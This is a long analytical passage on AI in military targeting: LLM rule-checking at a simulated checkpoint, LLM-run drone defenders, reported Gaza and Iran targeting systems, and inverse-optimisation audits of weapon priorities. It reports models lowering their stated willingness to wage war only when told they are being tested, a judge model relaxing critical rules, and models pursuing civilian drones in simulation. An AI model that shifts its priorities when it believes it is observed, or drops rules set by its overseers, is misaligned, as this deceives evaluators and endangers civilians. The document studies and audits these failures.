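One way to constrain a model is to give it written rules and have a second model check its plans. *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) tested this at a simulated military checkpoint with four gates, guarded by drones, ground vehicles and robots. The system has 30 rules, each labelled critical, high or medium priority. One critical rule forbids lethal force unless sensors confirm hostile intent, and a high-priority rule requires at least one device at every gate.

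When a command arrives, the software selects the three rules whose wording is most similar to it and adds them to the prompt. One model proposes actions, and a second model, the judge, checks them before the devices carry them out.

The software does not use the priority labels when it selects rules. In the paper's example, an unknown vehicle approaches the west gate, and the software retrieves rules about inspecting vehicles, verifying identities and protecting restricted zones, but not the critical rule on lethal force. If the judge receives only those three rules, it has no more basis than the first model for applying the missing one. A commander who labelled a rule critical would probably expect the system to consider it every time.

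Solanki and colleagues tested four small models with the same ten commands. Gemma-2B, the smallest, succeeded every time, both according to the judge and under a stricter standard that required models to follow every rule and action exactly. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 80 per cent with the judge and 70 per cent under the strict standard. Qwen-2.5-7B did worst, failing every command in three of the five categories, including policy conflicts.

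Ten commands are too few to establish reliability. If the results were independent, a system that succeeds 75 per cent of the time would pass all ten about once in 18 attempts. Only one command, which ordered every device to the east gate, openly called for a violation, and none called for the use of force. The test therefore provides no evidence on whether the system would obey its most important rule.

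The judge was also less strict than the rules. According to the paper, it could accept a plan that left some gates uncovered if the plan still met the overall monitoring goal. In such a case, the judge decides which rules can be relaxed, regardless of how the commander labeled them.

The first model and the judge were the same model with different instructions, so they may share blind spots, like Jacques's two munitions with the same recognition software.

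Detailed checklists can make language models more reliable judges. In a validation test of 27 cases by Li and colleagues, five models matched human experts' verdicts 88.9 per cent of the time on average with checklists and 71.1 per cent without them. Without checklists, the models judged a fifth of the lawful plans unlawful. Even with checklists, the best judges disagreed with the experts in two cases, an error rate larger than the gap between the two highest-scoring models in the main results. Those two models were also among the three judges that scored the plans.

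### Giving a model authority over priorities

In *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (October 2026) tested more systematically how much to leave to a language model. In their simplified game, four defenders protect a region against two or four intruders for 40 simulated seconds. Each interception removes both the defender and the intruder, so a defender resembles a single-use munition. Both sides use language models to choose tasks and conventional software to steer. A breach occurs when an intruder enters the region.

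The researchers compared three teams that all used the low-cost model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The breach rates below come from 240 episodes per team, under four sets of communication conditions.

| Team | How it assigns tasks | Episodes with a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | One defender's model assigns every task | 32% |
| Consensus | Each defender bids for tasks, and an auction resolves conflicts | 15% |
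| Independent | Each defender takes the task it bids highest for, with no auction | 29% |

Independent defenders often chose the same task. With perfect communication, at least two of them did so in 68 per cent of the checks, while the auction prevented this entirely. The commander team's model assigned scouting in only 16 of 39,077 tasks, and intruders were out of every defender's sight for 59 per cent of their active time, compared with 41 per cent for the consensus team. An observer might mistake the commander team's failure to detect distant intruders for a decision to give them low priority.

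The commander team's breach rate also rose most when communication was poor. Limiting the radio range raised it by 18 percentage points. Bursts of lost messages raised it by 10 points and false reports from a compromised defender by 12, but both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. The consensus team's rate changed by no more than 5 points under any condition.

Ullah and colleagues then varied how much authority the models in the consensus team had. A fixed formula calculates each defender's bids. With low authority, a model can rate each known intruder as a low, medium or high priority, choose one of four preset sets of weights, and mark up to three preferred tasks. It cannot remove the option of pursuing an intruder. With high authority, it sets 12 weights itself, within limits, and multiplies the value of pursuing each intruder by a number from 0 to 2, where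 0 makes the pursuit worthless.

Giving the low-cost model high authority raised the breach rate from 15 to 53 per cent. With four intruders, the rate rose from 23 to 77 per cent. The researchers added this comparison after seeing some results, which calls for some caution, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The main problem seems to have been that the low-cost model neglected the search. Once there was a known intruder, it typically raised the value of pursuit and gave very little weight to scouting and watching the approaches. Intruders then went unseen 53 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent under low authority. A model that follows an instruction to concentrate on known threats can therefore leave the region less safe.

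A more capable model, GPT-6.1 Sol, used high authority better. With perfect communication and four intruders, its team had breaches in 7 of 30 episodes, compared with 23 for the low-cost model with the same authority. The low-cost model's team also had breaches in 7 episodes when it had low authority, so in this test the extra freedom brought no improvement even for the stronger model.

### Birds and civilian drones

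Ullah and colleagues also added one bird and two civilian drones to each episode as false targets. The models received a picture of every object, and a defender that hit a false target was lost. Five team configurations played five episodes each. The three that used the low-cost model each lost between three and five of their 20 defenders this way, for a total of 12, 11 of them to civilian drones. The two that used GPT-6.1 Sol lost none to false targets. Both models often failed to recognise disguised intruders.

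Low authority prevents a model from ignoring a real intruder, but it also means that a model that correctly recognises a civilian drone can only give it a low priority, so a defender may still pursue it. With high authority, GPT-6.1 Sol removed the value of pursuit for every bird and for 91 per cent of civilian drones in its answers. A designer could avoid this dilemma by adding a separate step to decide whether an object is a lawful target before any model ranks the targets.

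A team that destroys a civilian drone loses only the defender, with no penalty for the harm. The game also has no bystanders or expected casualties, so it provides no evidence about proportionality. Many episodes without a breach ended with intruders still approaching, so a longer game would probably have produced more breaches.

### From simulations to fielded systems

Small changes to a prompt can alter the priorities a model appears to have in a simulation. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied five factors, including the chance of success and the number of civilian casualties. When Chupilkin added one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, average willingness fell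 from 20.7 to 7.3, with a drop for every model.

The extra sentence also changed which factors mattered most. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models. With it, civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12, mainly because the chance of success mattered less. The weight on civilian casualties did not clearly increase overall. The study concerned decisions to start a war, so it cannot show how the sentence would affect the choice of targets. But it does show that a model can appear to put civilians first during a test and apply different priorities when nobody mentions testing.

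The roles in the other experiments raise the same difficulty. Drinkall told each model that it was the decision authority of a nation, whereas a fielded system might receive sensor reports, rules of engagement and a short list of permitted targets. These inputs could prevent the civilian strikes he observed, but they could also cause new failures, as when the checkpoint system left a critical rule out of its prompt.

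Such simulations are better at showing that a failure is possible than at estimating how often it would happen. If a model strikes a hospital in a simulation, a military has good reason to test for that behaviour in any system built on the model. A few runs without failures are much weaker evidence. GPT-6.1 Sol's teams lost no defenders to false targets in ten episodes, but that would not be surprising even if such losses occurred in one episode in five.

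Comparisons under identical conditions are more informative. The researchers found the consensus team's advantage over the commander team in a comparison they had planned in advance, using 30 matched sets of starting positions. Even so, a change in the conditions could reverse such a result. The game paused whenever a model was working. GPT-6.1 Sol took a median of 5.7 seconds to answer, long enough for an intruder at full speed to travel more than 11 units, which is further than the radius of the defended region. A slower but more capable model might therefore lose its advantage if the game ran in real time.

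## Harm limits and munition choices in Gaza and Iran

Reports from the war in Gaza and the 2026 war on Iran describe software that helped propose targets and people who approved the strikes. These are mainly cases of decision support, so they are poor evidence of how a fully autonomous weapon would behave. They do show priorities, casualty limits and scarce munitions working together in real campaigns. They also involve the time people have to check each target, a resource the earlier examples left out.

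### Lavender and the Gospel

Much of the public information about Lavender comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call that relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described software that rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to +972 Magazine, the software marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war.

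The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposed buildings rather than people as targets. The Conversation describes a third reported tool, Where's Daddy?, which alerted the military when a person marked by Lavender returned home, often to their family.

Lavender's rating expressed how likely a person was to be a fighter, not their military value. A junior fighter could have a higher rating than a commander if the data on the fighter were clearer. The officers said that value depended on rank, and that rank affected how many civilians a strike was allowed to kill and which munition the air force used.

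Abraham reports that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative it targeted. On several occasions it approved more than 100 for a battalion or brigade commander. One source told the Guardian that the limit for junior targets went up and down, and was once as low as five. The officers also said that the army preferred to attack junior targets with unguided bombs, which could bring down a whole house on the people inside, because precise bombs were expensive and in short supply.

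A New York Times investigation in December 2024 supported part of this account. It described an order of 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike. An order the next day limited the total to 500 civilians a day, but the military dropped that limit two days later. Each strike then had a limit but the total did not, the same arrangement that allowed 14 expected casualties in the village example. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack, but said it had followed the law.

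### The Israeli military's denials

The military rejects much of the account of Lavender. In a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said it was not a list of operatives eligible for attack. According to The Washington Times (2024), it also said its analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules. As for the allowances, the military said in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) that it weighs expected harm and military advantage for each target individually, not by category.

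The two sides could agree about what the software does and still disagree about how it was used. A database that cross-references intelligence becomes a target list if officers adopt its output without checking. Abraham's sources said officers did this, spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was male. Officers may not have had time to verify each target, even if written rules required it.

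Fortune (2024) could not verify the unnamed sources' claims. RUSI, a British defence think tank, notes in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that nobody can fully test these claims unless the military gives access to its systems. The main points still in doubt are how often officers used the highest allowances, how long they usually spent on a target, and how closely the choice of munition depended on the target's rank.

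### How rank, allowance and munition cost would combine

An example with invented numbers shows how the reported rules could produce the reported pattern. Killing a junior operative is worth 4 units of value, and killing a commander is worth 50. A precise bomb has a 0.9 chance of killing the target, but using it gives up 6 units of value elsewhere. An unguided bomb has a 0.5 chance and gives up 1 unit. The allowance is 15 civilian deaths for the junior operative and 100 for the commander.

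| Target and bomb | Expected gain | Gain after bomb's opportunity cost | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior, precise | 3.6 | −2.4 | 4 |
| Junior, unguided | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Commander, precise | 45 | 39 | 30 |
| Commander, unguided | 25 | 24 | 60 |

All four options are within the allowances, so civilian harm does not affect the choice between them. The rule selects the precise bomb for the commander and the more harmful unguided bomb for the junior operative, who is the less important target. Expected deaths per unit of gain are nine times as high for the junior operative as for the commander.

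Suppose there are 100 junior operatives for every commander. Strikes on the junior operatives would then be expected to kill 1,200 civilians, compared with 30 for the strike on the commander. Commanders would account for about 2 per cent of the expected civilian deaths, even though the allowance for each commander is much higher than for each junior operative.

Raising the allowance for junior targets from 15 to 20 changes nothing. Lowering it to 5 rules out the unguided bomb, and the precise bomb's opportunity cost exceeds the target's value, so the strike does not happen and expected deaths fall from 12 to zero. If a larger supply of precise bombs lowered their opportunity cost from 6 to 2, the rule would assign one to the junior target and expected deaths would fall from 12 to 4, with the same priorities and allowance.

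Striking fighters at home adds to the harm. A junior fighter is easier to find at home than at a military site, but his family is more likely to be there. Under a cap, the rule does not favor waiting for him to leave as long as the harm estimate stays within the allowance, but a harm penalty would.

The estimate itself may be too low. Abraham's sources said that software estimated the number of people in a house by taking the number in pre-war records and reducing it by the share of residents thought to have left the neighbourhood. If records list 20 people in a house and 60 per cent of the neighbourhood has left, the estimate is eight. If all 20 stayed, a strike that endangers them would still fall within an allowance of 15.

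Identification errors come on top of this. The officers said that the army adopted Lavender's lists after a sample check found them about 90 per cent accurate. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them would have had no real connection to the armed groups, and a strike on one of them would have had no military target. Sources quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Used AI System ‘Lavender’ to Identify Palestinian Potential Targets* said that, when the definition of an operative was broader, the output included police officers and civil defence workers. One said that "it would be a shame to waste bombs" on them. He was describing an engagement threshold and gave the cost of the bomb as the reason for sparing these people, although he added that they did not really endanger soldiers.

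The example shows only that the reported rules are consistent with one another. Other causes could have produced the same ruins. A squadron might have had no precise bombs left that day, or the Gospel might have proposed the building for a reason unrelated to the man living there.

### Maven and the strike on Minab

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

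Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed how to attack, including which munitions to use. It therefore helped both to find targets and to match weapons to them, which is a version of the weapon-target assignment problem. Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, has insisted that humans approved the strikes.

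On the first day, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that the local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, and that independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Other counts are as high as 180.

The school stood beside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. A fence separated the two by 2016. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the Defense Intelligence Agency's target data still labelled the building as military when the agency passed it to Central Command. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the change was visible in satellite imagery, with separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area on Google Earth as early as 2017.

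An intelligence analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the note never reached those planning the strike because the relevant systems did not communicate, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes a different failure, citing three sources who told CNN that alerts in the target-development software had repeatedly warned users to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true, since a general alert about old data is different from a specific note about one building. The first failure calls for better links between databases, and the second for a rule that nobody can approve a target until someone has dealt with the alert.

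If planners believed the building was a naval facility, the Minab strike was an identification error, like the bus mistaken for a troop carrier, and a lower casualty limit would probably not have saved the children. The reported strikes on junior operatives' homes in Gaza were different because officers allegedly expected and accepted civilian deaths.

### How far the software was responsible

Accounts differ on the software's part in the strike. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* likewise cited sources who blamed people. By September, Bloomberg was reporting that an unreleased Pentagon review had found that outdated intelligence and satellite images, staffing cuts, and over-reliance on AI all contributed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed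 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that review, but its headline goes further than the findings it describes. O'Connor's November article in Newsweek also cites media reports of outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Even if that is correct, the criticism may still be valid. Software that accurately passes on a false label has worked as designed, but people may check the label less carefully because it arrives in a finished strike plan. Former officials similarly told O'Connor that the systems largely did what they were programmed to do, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

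Pentagon figures published in 2024 put the accuracy of Maven's image recognition at about 60 per cent, and below 30 per cent in bad conditions, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. These figures are old, and the false label on the school came from a database, so they are weak evidence about the cause of this strike. Given such low accuracy, though, commanders probably could not have relied on the software to detect that a supposed naval building had become a school.

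The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. KEYT reported that independent investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, but an American official told CNN that the command needed to look further because the failures went back years. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

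The main public official findings come from a fact-finding mission of the UN Human Rights Council, which reported in September. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the compound. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article on the campaigning site Antiwar.com, quotes the mission as saying that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness. The White House and the State Department rejected the report (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). The finding is not legally binding, and the mission reached it without the Pentagon's records.

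### Reviewers' time as a limit

A system that proposes targets faster than people can check them makes reviewers' time scarce. The average time available is:

minutes per target = (reviewers × minutes each works) / (targets × checks per target)

The number of people who reviewed targets for the Iran war is not public, so the staffing figures in this table are invented. The table assumes 1,000 targets in a day and 12 hours of uninterrupted work per reviewer.

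| Reviewers | One person checks each target | Two people check each target |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| 20 | 14.4 minutes | 7.2 minutes |
| 100 | 72 minutes | 36 minutes |

Over the first month, targets averaged about 430 a day, which would give 20 reviewers roughly 33 minutes to check each one once. A monthly average would therefore not show how little time they had on the first day.

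These figures assume that all checking took place on the day of the strikes. Militaries usually prepare an opening attack well in advance, so planners may have had weeks to look at Minab. The label had been wrong for about a decade, so extra minutes on 28 February would have helped only if someone had used them to look at a recent image. An auditor would need to know when a person last examined the building and how busy the staff were that morning.

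At the reported 20 seconds per name, one person could review all 37,000 names in Gaza in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At 20 minutes per name, the review would take more than 1,500 such days. A military that wanted the longer check would have needed 60 times as many reviewer-hours or a much shorter list.

Time spent reviewing one target can't be spent on another, just as a munition used on one target can't be used on another. Suppose 20 reviewers have 14,400 minutes between them to check 1,000 targets, of which 20 are civilian buildings with outdated labels. Suppose also that a five-minute check finds 30 per cent of such errors and a further hour raises this to 90 per cent. After spending five minutes on every target, the reviewers would have time to spend the further hour on only about 150 of them.

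If reviewers choose the 150 targets with the highest military value, and these include three of the errors, they will find about eight errors in total and miss 12. If they choose the 150 with the oldest information, and these include 15 of the errors, they will find 15 and miss five with the same staff, hours and target list. Reviewers who followed a priority list written to direct weapons would therefore check the wrong files.

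Strikes on low-value targets are a particular risk under such a system because these targets receive the least attention, even though a small military advantage can justify only a small amount of civilian harm. In Gaza, for example, the junior operatives who made up most of Lavender's list reportedly received brief checks.

Commanders could limit the number of approvals per hour, so that extra proposals wait and reviewers don't shorten each check. That would reduce military advantage when targets move. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. If he is right, a slower rate might have lost less of that advantage than they assumed, at least for fixed targets such as buildings.

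### What an outside auditor does not have

Besides the physical remains of the strikes, an outside auditor would need the following evidence, most of which is not public.

| Evidence needed | Gaza | Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Why the target was on the list | Lavender's rating for the person, the data behind it and the cut-off in force that day | The full history of the database entry, including the 2019 note and any alerts |
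| The harm limit and who set it | The written orders, with dates and ranks, to test the officers' accounts and the military's denial | The casualty cut-off for the opening strikes and the level of command that approved this one |
| The harm estimate | The predicted number of people in each house and how the software calculated it | The estimate for the school building, and whether it included any civilians |
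| The choice of munition | Stocks of precise and unguided bombs at the time, and the alternatives considered | The attack options that Maven or its users proposed |
| Human review | How long each officer spent, what was on the screen and how often officers rejected a target | The same, plus the date of the last image anyone examined |
| Assessment afterwards | Deaths in each strike compared with the estimate | The Pentagon's unpublished findings |

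Data on how often officers in Gaza rejected targets would be especially useful. If they approved nearly every name in 20 seconds, that would support the claim that they acted as a "rubber stamp", but the claim would be much harder to maintain if they rejected one in five. Neither the army nor its critics have published a rejection rate.

One of the usual records of a strike may not exist for Minab. An American official told CNN that the Pentagon's investigation was meant to replace the third phase of the normal post-strike assessment, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency would have reviewed the strike further. A source said that this review could not have settled who was at fault but could have served as evidence. According to Shalev, the UN investigators wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

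## Inferring a system's priorities from its engagement record

Suppose an auditor had the kind of records that are missing for Gaza and Minab, but for a fully autonomous weapon. The records would show what the system attacked and what it left alone, but they might not show the values behind those choices, which could lie in learned weights or in software that the manufacturer refuses to disclose. The auditor could still work backwards by looking for values that would make the recorded choices the best ones available.

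### Working backwards from choices

Ordinary optimisation starts from an objective and some limits and computes the best decision. Inverse optimisation starts from the decisions and computes an objective, or limits, that would make them the best or nearly the best, as Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021) explain in their survey *Inverse Optimization*. If θ stands for the unknown numbers, such as a harm penalty, every alternative open to the system gives one inequality:

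score of the chosen plan under θ ≥ score of the alternative under θ

Each inequality can rule out some values of θ, and the auditor keeps the values that satisfy all of them.

Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to sequences of decisions in which each choice affects later ones. It searches for a reward function, a numerical score for what happens at each step, under which the observed behaviour would have the highest total score. Saving a munition can then be the best choice because using it later may add more to the total.

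In the A, B, C example, the system had two munitions and attacked B and C. Suppose the auditor knows the values (10, 6 and 5) and the expected casualties (6, 1 and 0), and assumes a penalty of λ per casualty. Attacking B and C scores 11 − λ. Three of the other plans narrow down λ:

| Plan not chosen | Score | What the choice of B and C implies |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 16 − 7λ | λ is at least 5/6 |
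| A and C | 15 − 6λ | λ is at least 0.8 |
| C alone | 5 | λ is at most 6 |

The penalty therefore lies between 5/6 and 6. The system's refusal to attack A sets the lower limit, and its attack on B sets the upper limit, because a higher penalty would have prevented that attack. If the record listed only attacks, the auditor would lose the lower limit and could not rule out a penalty of zero.

A harm cap explains the same choices equally well, provided it is at least 1 and below 6.

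### Separating a cap from a penalty

The auditor can tell a cap from a penalty by running the system's software on the same scene with A's value raised from 10 to 20. With a penalty of 1, A scores 14, while B and C score 5 each, so the system attacks A. With a cap of 5, the system still does not attack A.

If the system attacks A, it has no cap below 6. A refusal could result from either such a cap or a penalty above 2.8. Raising A's value to 37 would distinguish the two, because any penalty up to 6 would then favour attacking A, and the original record already rules out higher penalties. A system that still refuses A is not using a fixed penalty per casualty.

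The auditor can learn more by finding the highest expected harm that the system accepts at each value. In this table, the system has one munition, one target in view and no later encounters.

| Target value | Penalty of 1 | Cap of 5 | Cap of 5 and penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 casualties | 5 casualties | 4 casualties |
| 10 | 10 casualties | 5 casualties | 5 casualties |
| 20 | 20 casualties | 5 casualties | 5 casualties |

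A system with both a cap and a penalty behaves like the penalty system when targets have low value and like the capped system when they have high value, so the test needs both kinds of target. Even then, the result holds only for the range of values tested, because a penalty that rises steeply with each extra casualty could look like a cap until a sufficiently valuable target appeared.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which covers methods for inferring limits from behaviour, gives a similar example. A traveller can take the shortest route, worth 10, which passes through a certain place, or a second route, worth 9, which avoids it. The traveller always takes the second route. The place may be forbidden, or entering it may carry a penalty of more than 1, say 2. If the value of the second route falls to 7, a traveller who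 faces the penalty switches to the shortest route, which is worth 8 after the penalty, while a traveller who obeys a prohibition still takes the second route.

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang et al., 2025) proves a more general version. Changes in the rewards or the environment can cancel out an inferred penalty, but an inferred constraint still protects the critical situations that the old and new environments share. However, inferring a constraint takes more data. The paper's upper bound on the number of samples is larger for constraints by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight on each further step into the future. When γ is 0.9, the bound is 100 times larger.

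An auditor who reports a run of refusals as a cap could therefore give false reassurance if the system really uses a penalty.

### Separating restraint from the saving of munitions

Scarce munitions can produce the same refusals as concern for civilians. A system with a harm penalty engages a target of value v and expected casualties h when:

v − λ × h ≥ c

Here c is the opportunity cost of the munition. The truck is worth 4, and striking it is expected to cause three casualties. With one munition and four encounters remaining, c is 7.54, so the system passes over the truck whatever the penalty is, and the refusal does not reveal how it weighs civilian harm. At the last encounter c is zero, so a refusal would imply a penalty above 4/3 or a cap below 3.

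The auditor therefore has to keep the scene fixed, with the same truck, people and sensor data, and vary the munitions and time left. Suppose the system has one munition and later targets pose no danger to civilians. Then c is 1.3 if the chance of one more encounter is 25 per cent, and 0.52 if it is 10 per cent. A system that holds fire at 25 per cent and engages at 10 per cent has a penalty between 0.9 and 1.16. If it holds fire even when a saved munition is worth nothing, scarcity is not the reason.

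Economists face the same problem when they study how much people value the future. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) describes the standard experiment, which varies future rewards and holds current ones fixed. The paper also shows that without such variation, a researcher can assume any weight on the future and some set of current values will fit the choices exactly. For example, an auditor who assumes that the system never looks ahead will take the early refusal of the truck as proof of a penalty above 4/3, while an auditor who assumes that it does look ahead will learn nothing from the same refusal.

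Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) argue in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it is more natural to infer the reward and the planning horizon together than to fix the horizon in advance.

The test needs a variable that affects expected future payoffs but not current ones. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) calls this condition an exclusion restriction. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) shows that each such restriction gives an equation whose only unknown is the weight on the future. The equation may have several solutions, so an auditor should test more than one level of munitions.

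The number of munitions left can usually vary while the scene, including the expected harm, stays fixed, but not if the system carries different kinds. If the last one is a large unguided bomb, reducing the stock also raises the expected harm. Less remaining flight time can also raise it if low fuel forces the system to attack from a direction that endangers more people.

### Limits that more data cannot remove

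In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterised the set of all reward functions under which a given behaviour is optimal. The set is usually large. It always includes a reward of zero for everything, because every behaviour is then equally good. Doubling every target value and the harm penalty also leaves the system's choices unchanged, so an auditor who does not know those values can express the harm penalty only relative to a target. For example, one casualty might count for a quarter as much as a truck. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still describes inverse reinforcement learning as inherently ill-posed.

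*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much ambiguity about a system's reward function remains even with unlimited data. One kind matters especially for weapons, which is that systems with different priorities can make the same choices in trials and different choices elsewhere. Suppose that every attack in a trial area has a 10 per cent chance of killing ten civilians and otherwise kills nobody. One system subtracts 1 from a target's value for each expected death, which comes to 1 per attack. Another subtracts 1 for every attack, whatever the risk. Both make the same choices in the trial area. In a town where the chance of ten deaths is 50 per cent, the first system subtracts 5 and refuses to attack a truck worth 4, while the second still subtracts 1 and attacks it.

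Skalse and colleagues prove that, with this kind of ambiguity, data from one environment can leave the inferred reward almost unconstrained in environments where outcomes have different probabilities. Data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. Any ambiguity that remains does not matter if every remaining candidate leads to the same answer to the auditor's question. For example, any penalty between 5/6 and 6 predicts the same attacks in the original A, B, C scene, so the auditor needs a narrower range only to predict attacks in other scenes.

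These results assume that the observer knows how the system turns its goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide behaviour into a reward function and a planner, the process that turns rewards into choices, and show that any reward function fits any behaviour if there are no limits on what the planner can be. A system that spares civilians might value their lives and plan well, or it might value harming them and always choose the option it values least.

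Armstrong and Mindermann argue that those two descriptions are about equally simple, so preferring the simpler one does not help. Observing the system in more environments does not necessarily help either. An attack on a truck beside a school is a more realistic example. The system may have a low penalty for harm and plan soundly, or it may have a high penalty but sometimes leave nearby buildings out of the calculation.

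Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions about the reward or the planner that they cannot get from behaviour alone. They studied people, whose planning nobody can read directly. An auditor of conventional weapon software can read the code to see how the system compares its options. The code of a neural network or a language model reveals little about why it makes a particular choice, so auditors of these systems face the same difficulty as observers of people.

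Researchers have begun to use inverse reinforcement learning on language models. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) treats a model's outputs as demonstrations and infers what the model seems to optimise. It then uses the inferred objective to train a model, mainly to produce less toxic text, and checks whether training goes as it would with the true objective. *IR³* (2026) also examines the inferred reward's internal features, and notes that inverse reinforcement learning has seen limited use for auditing language models after training. Neither paper concerns weapons, but an auditor could test an inferred objective in a similar way, for instance by inferring a harm penalty from half of an engagement record and using it to predict the other half.

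### What the engagement record must hold

The draft before the Geneva expert group in July 2026 included requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, which the ICRC supported in its August working paper. These requirements don't specify what a record should contain. In *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, the international lawyer Davit Khachatryan wants a record of the information the system used, the options considered or rejected, and how the expected advantage was balanced against civilian harm.

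Inference needs some further entries for each decision.

| Entry | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Every available option, including holding fire and using another munition | Attacks alone cannot show that civilian harm counted at all |
| The label and confidence for each object | A wrong label can look like indifference to harm |
| The harm estimate for each option at the time | Later casualty figures give the wrong price of harm |
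| Munitions of each type, flight time left and the forecast of later encounters | They determine the opportunity cost |
| The values, caps, penalties and excluded zones in force, and who set them | The auditor can compare the stated rule with the inferred one |
| The software version in control | Different versions may follow different rules |
| The sensor data and other inputs | The auditor can rerun the decision with one thing changed |

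The inference depends on using the harm estimate the system had when it decided to attack. Suppose that at the last encounter the system estimates one casualty and attacks a truck worth 4, and six people die. The estimate implies a penalty of at most 4 per casualty. An auditor who used the six deaths instead would conclude that the penalty was at most 0.67, and would mistake a bad estimate for a low weight on harm.

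The software controlling an aircraft can change even during a flight. Gerald Mako's *Compliance by Design II* (Lieber Institute, 2026) describes a test in April in which control of an aircraft passed between three companies' autonomy software over three hours. If a combat record did not show which software was in control, an auditor might combine choices made under three different rules and infer priorities that match none of them. Mako also warns that auditable decision logs are difficult to generate and that frequent remote updates make them harder to keep current.

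Khachatryan wants the records to be tamper-resistant, but they also have to survive the mission. A search munition that destroys itself in an attack destroys any record on board, so it has to transmit the record first, which an enemy may prevent by jamming the link. The lost records would then come disproportionately from attacks, and the surviving ones would make the munitions look more restrained than they were.

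### Three measures for an audit

An auditor can use such a record to calculate how often the system chose a lower-priority target over a higher-priority one, how often it exceeded its cap, and how much weight its choices imply it gave to harm relative to the value of a target.

The priority reversal rate is:

decisions that engaged a lower-ranked target and left a higher-ranked one / decisions in which both were available

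"Available" here means that the system had detected and classified the target and could reach it. The choice of B and C over A counts as a reversal, and avoiding harm to civilians is a good reason for it. A system that followed the ranking strictly would have a reversal rate of zero but seven expected casualties. The auditor should sort reversals by cause, such as a harm limit, low confidence or an unreliable munition, and investigate those with no such cause. The rate also leaves out much of what a searching weapon does, because such a weapon seldom has two targets in view at once. An auditor should separately count missions in which the system passed over a high-priority target and later attacked a lower-priority one.

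The cap exceedance rate is:

engagements with a harm estimate above the cap / all engagements

If the software applies the casualty cap correctly, the system never carries out an attack whose estimated casualties exceed it, so any such attack in the record points to a fault or to someone overriding the cap. But the absence of such attacks is informative only if the system had opportunities to make them, and a handful of opportunities would not establish much. The auditor should also report how often actual casualties exceeded the cap, because that measures the quality of the estimates.

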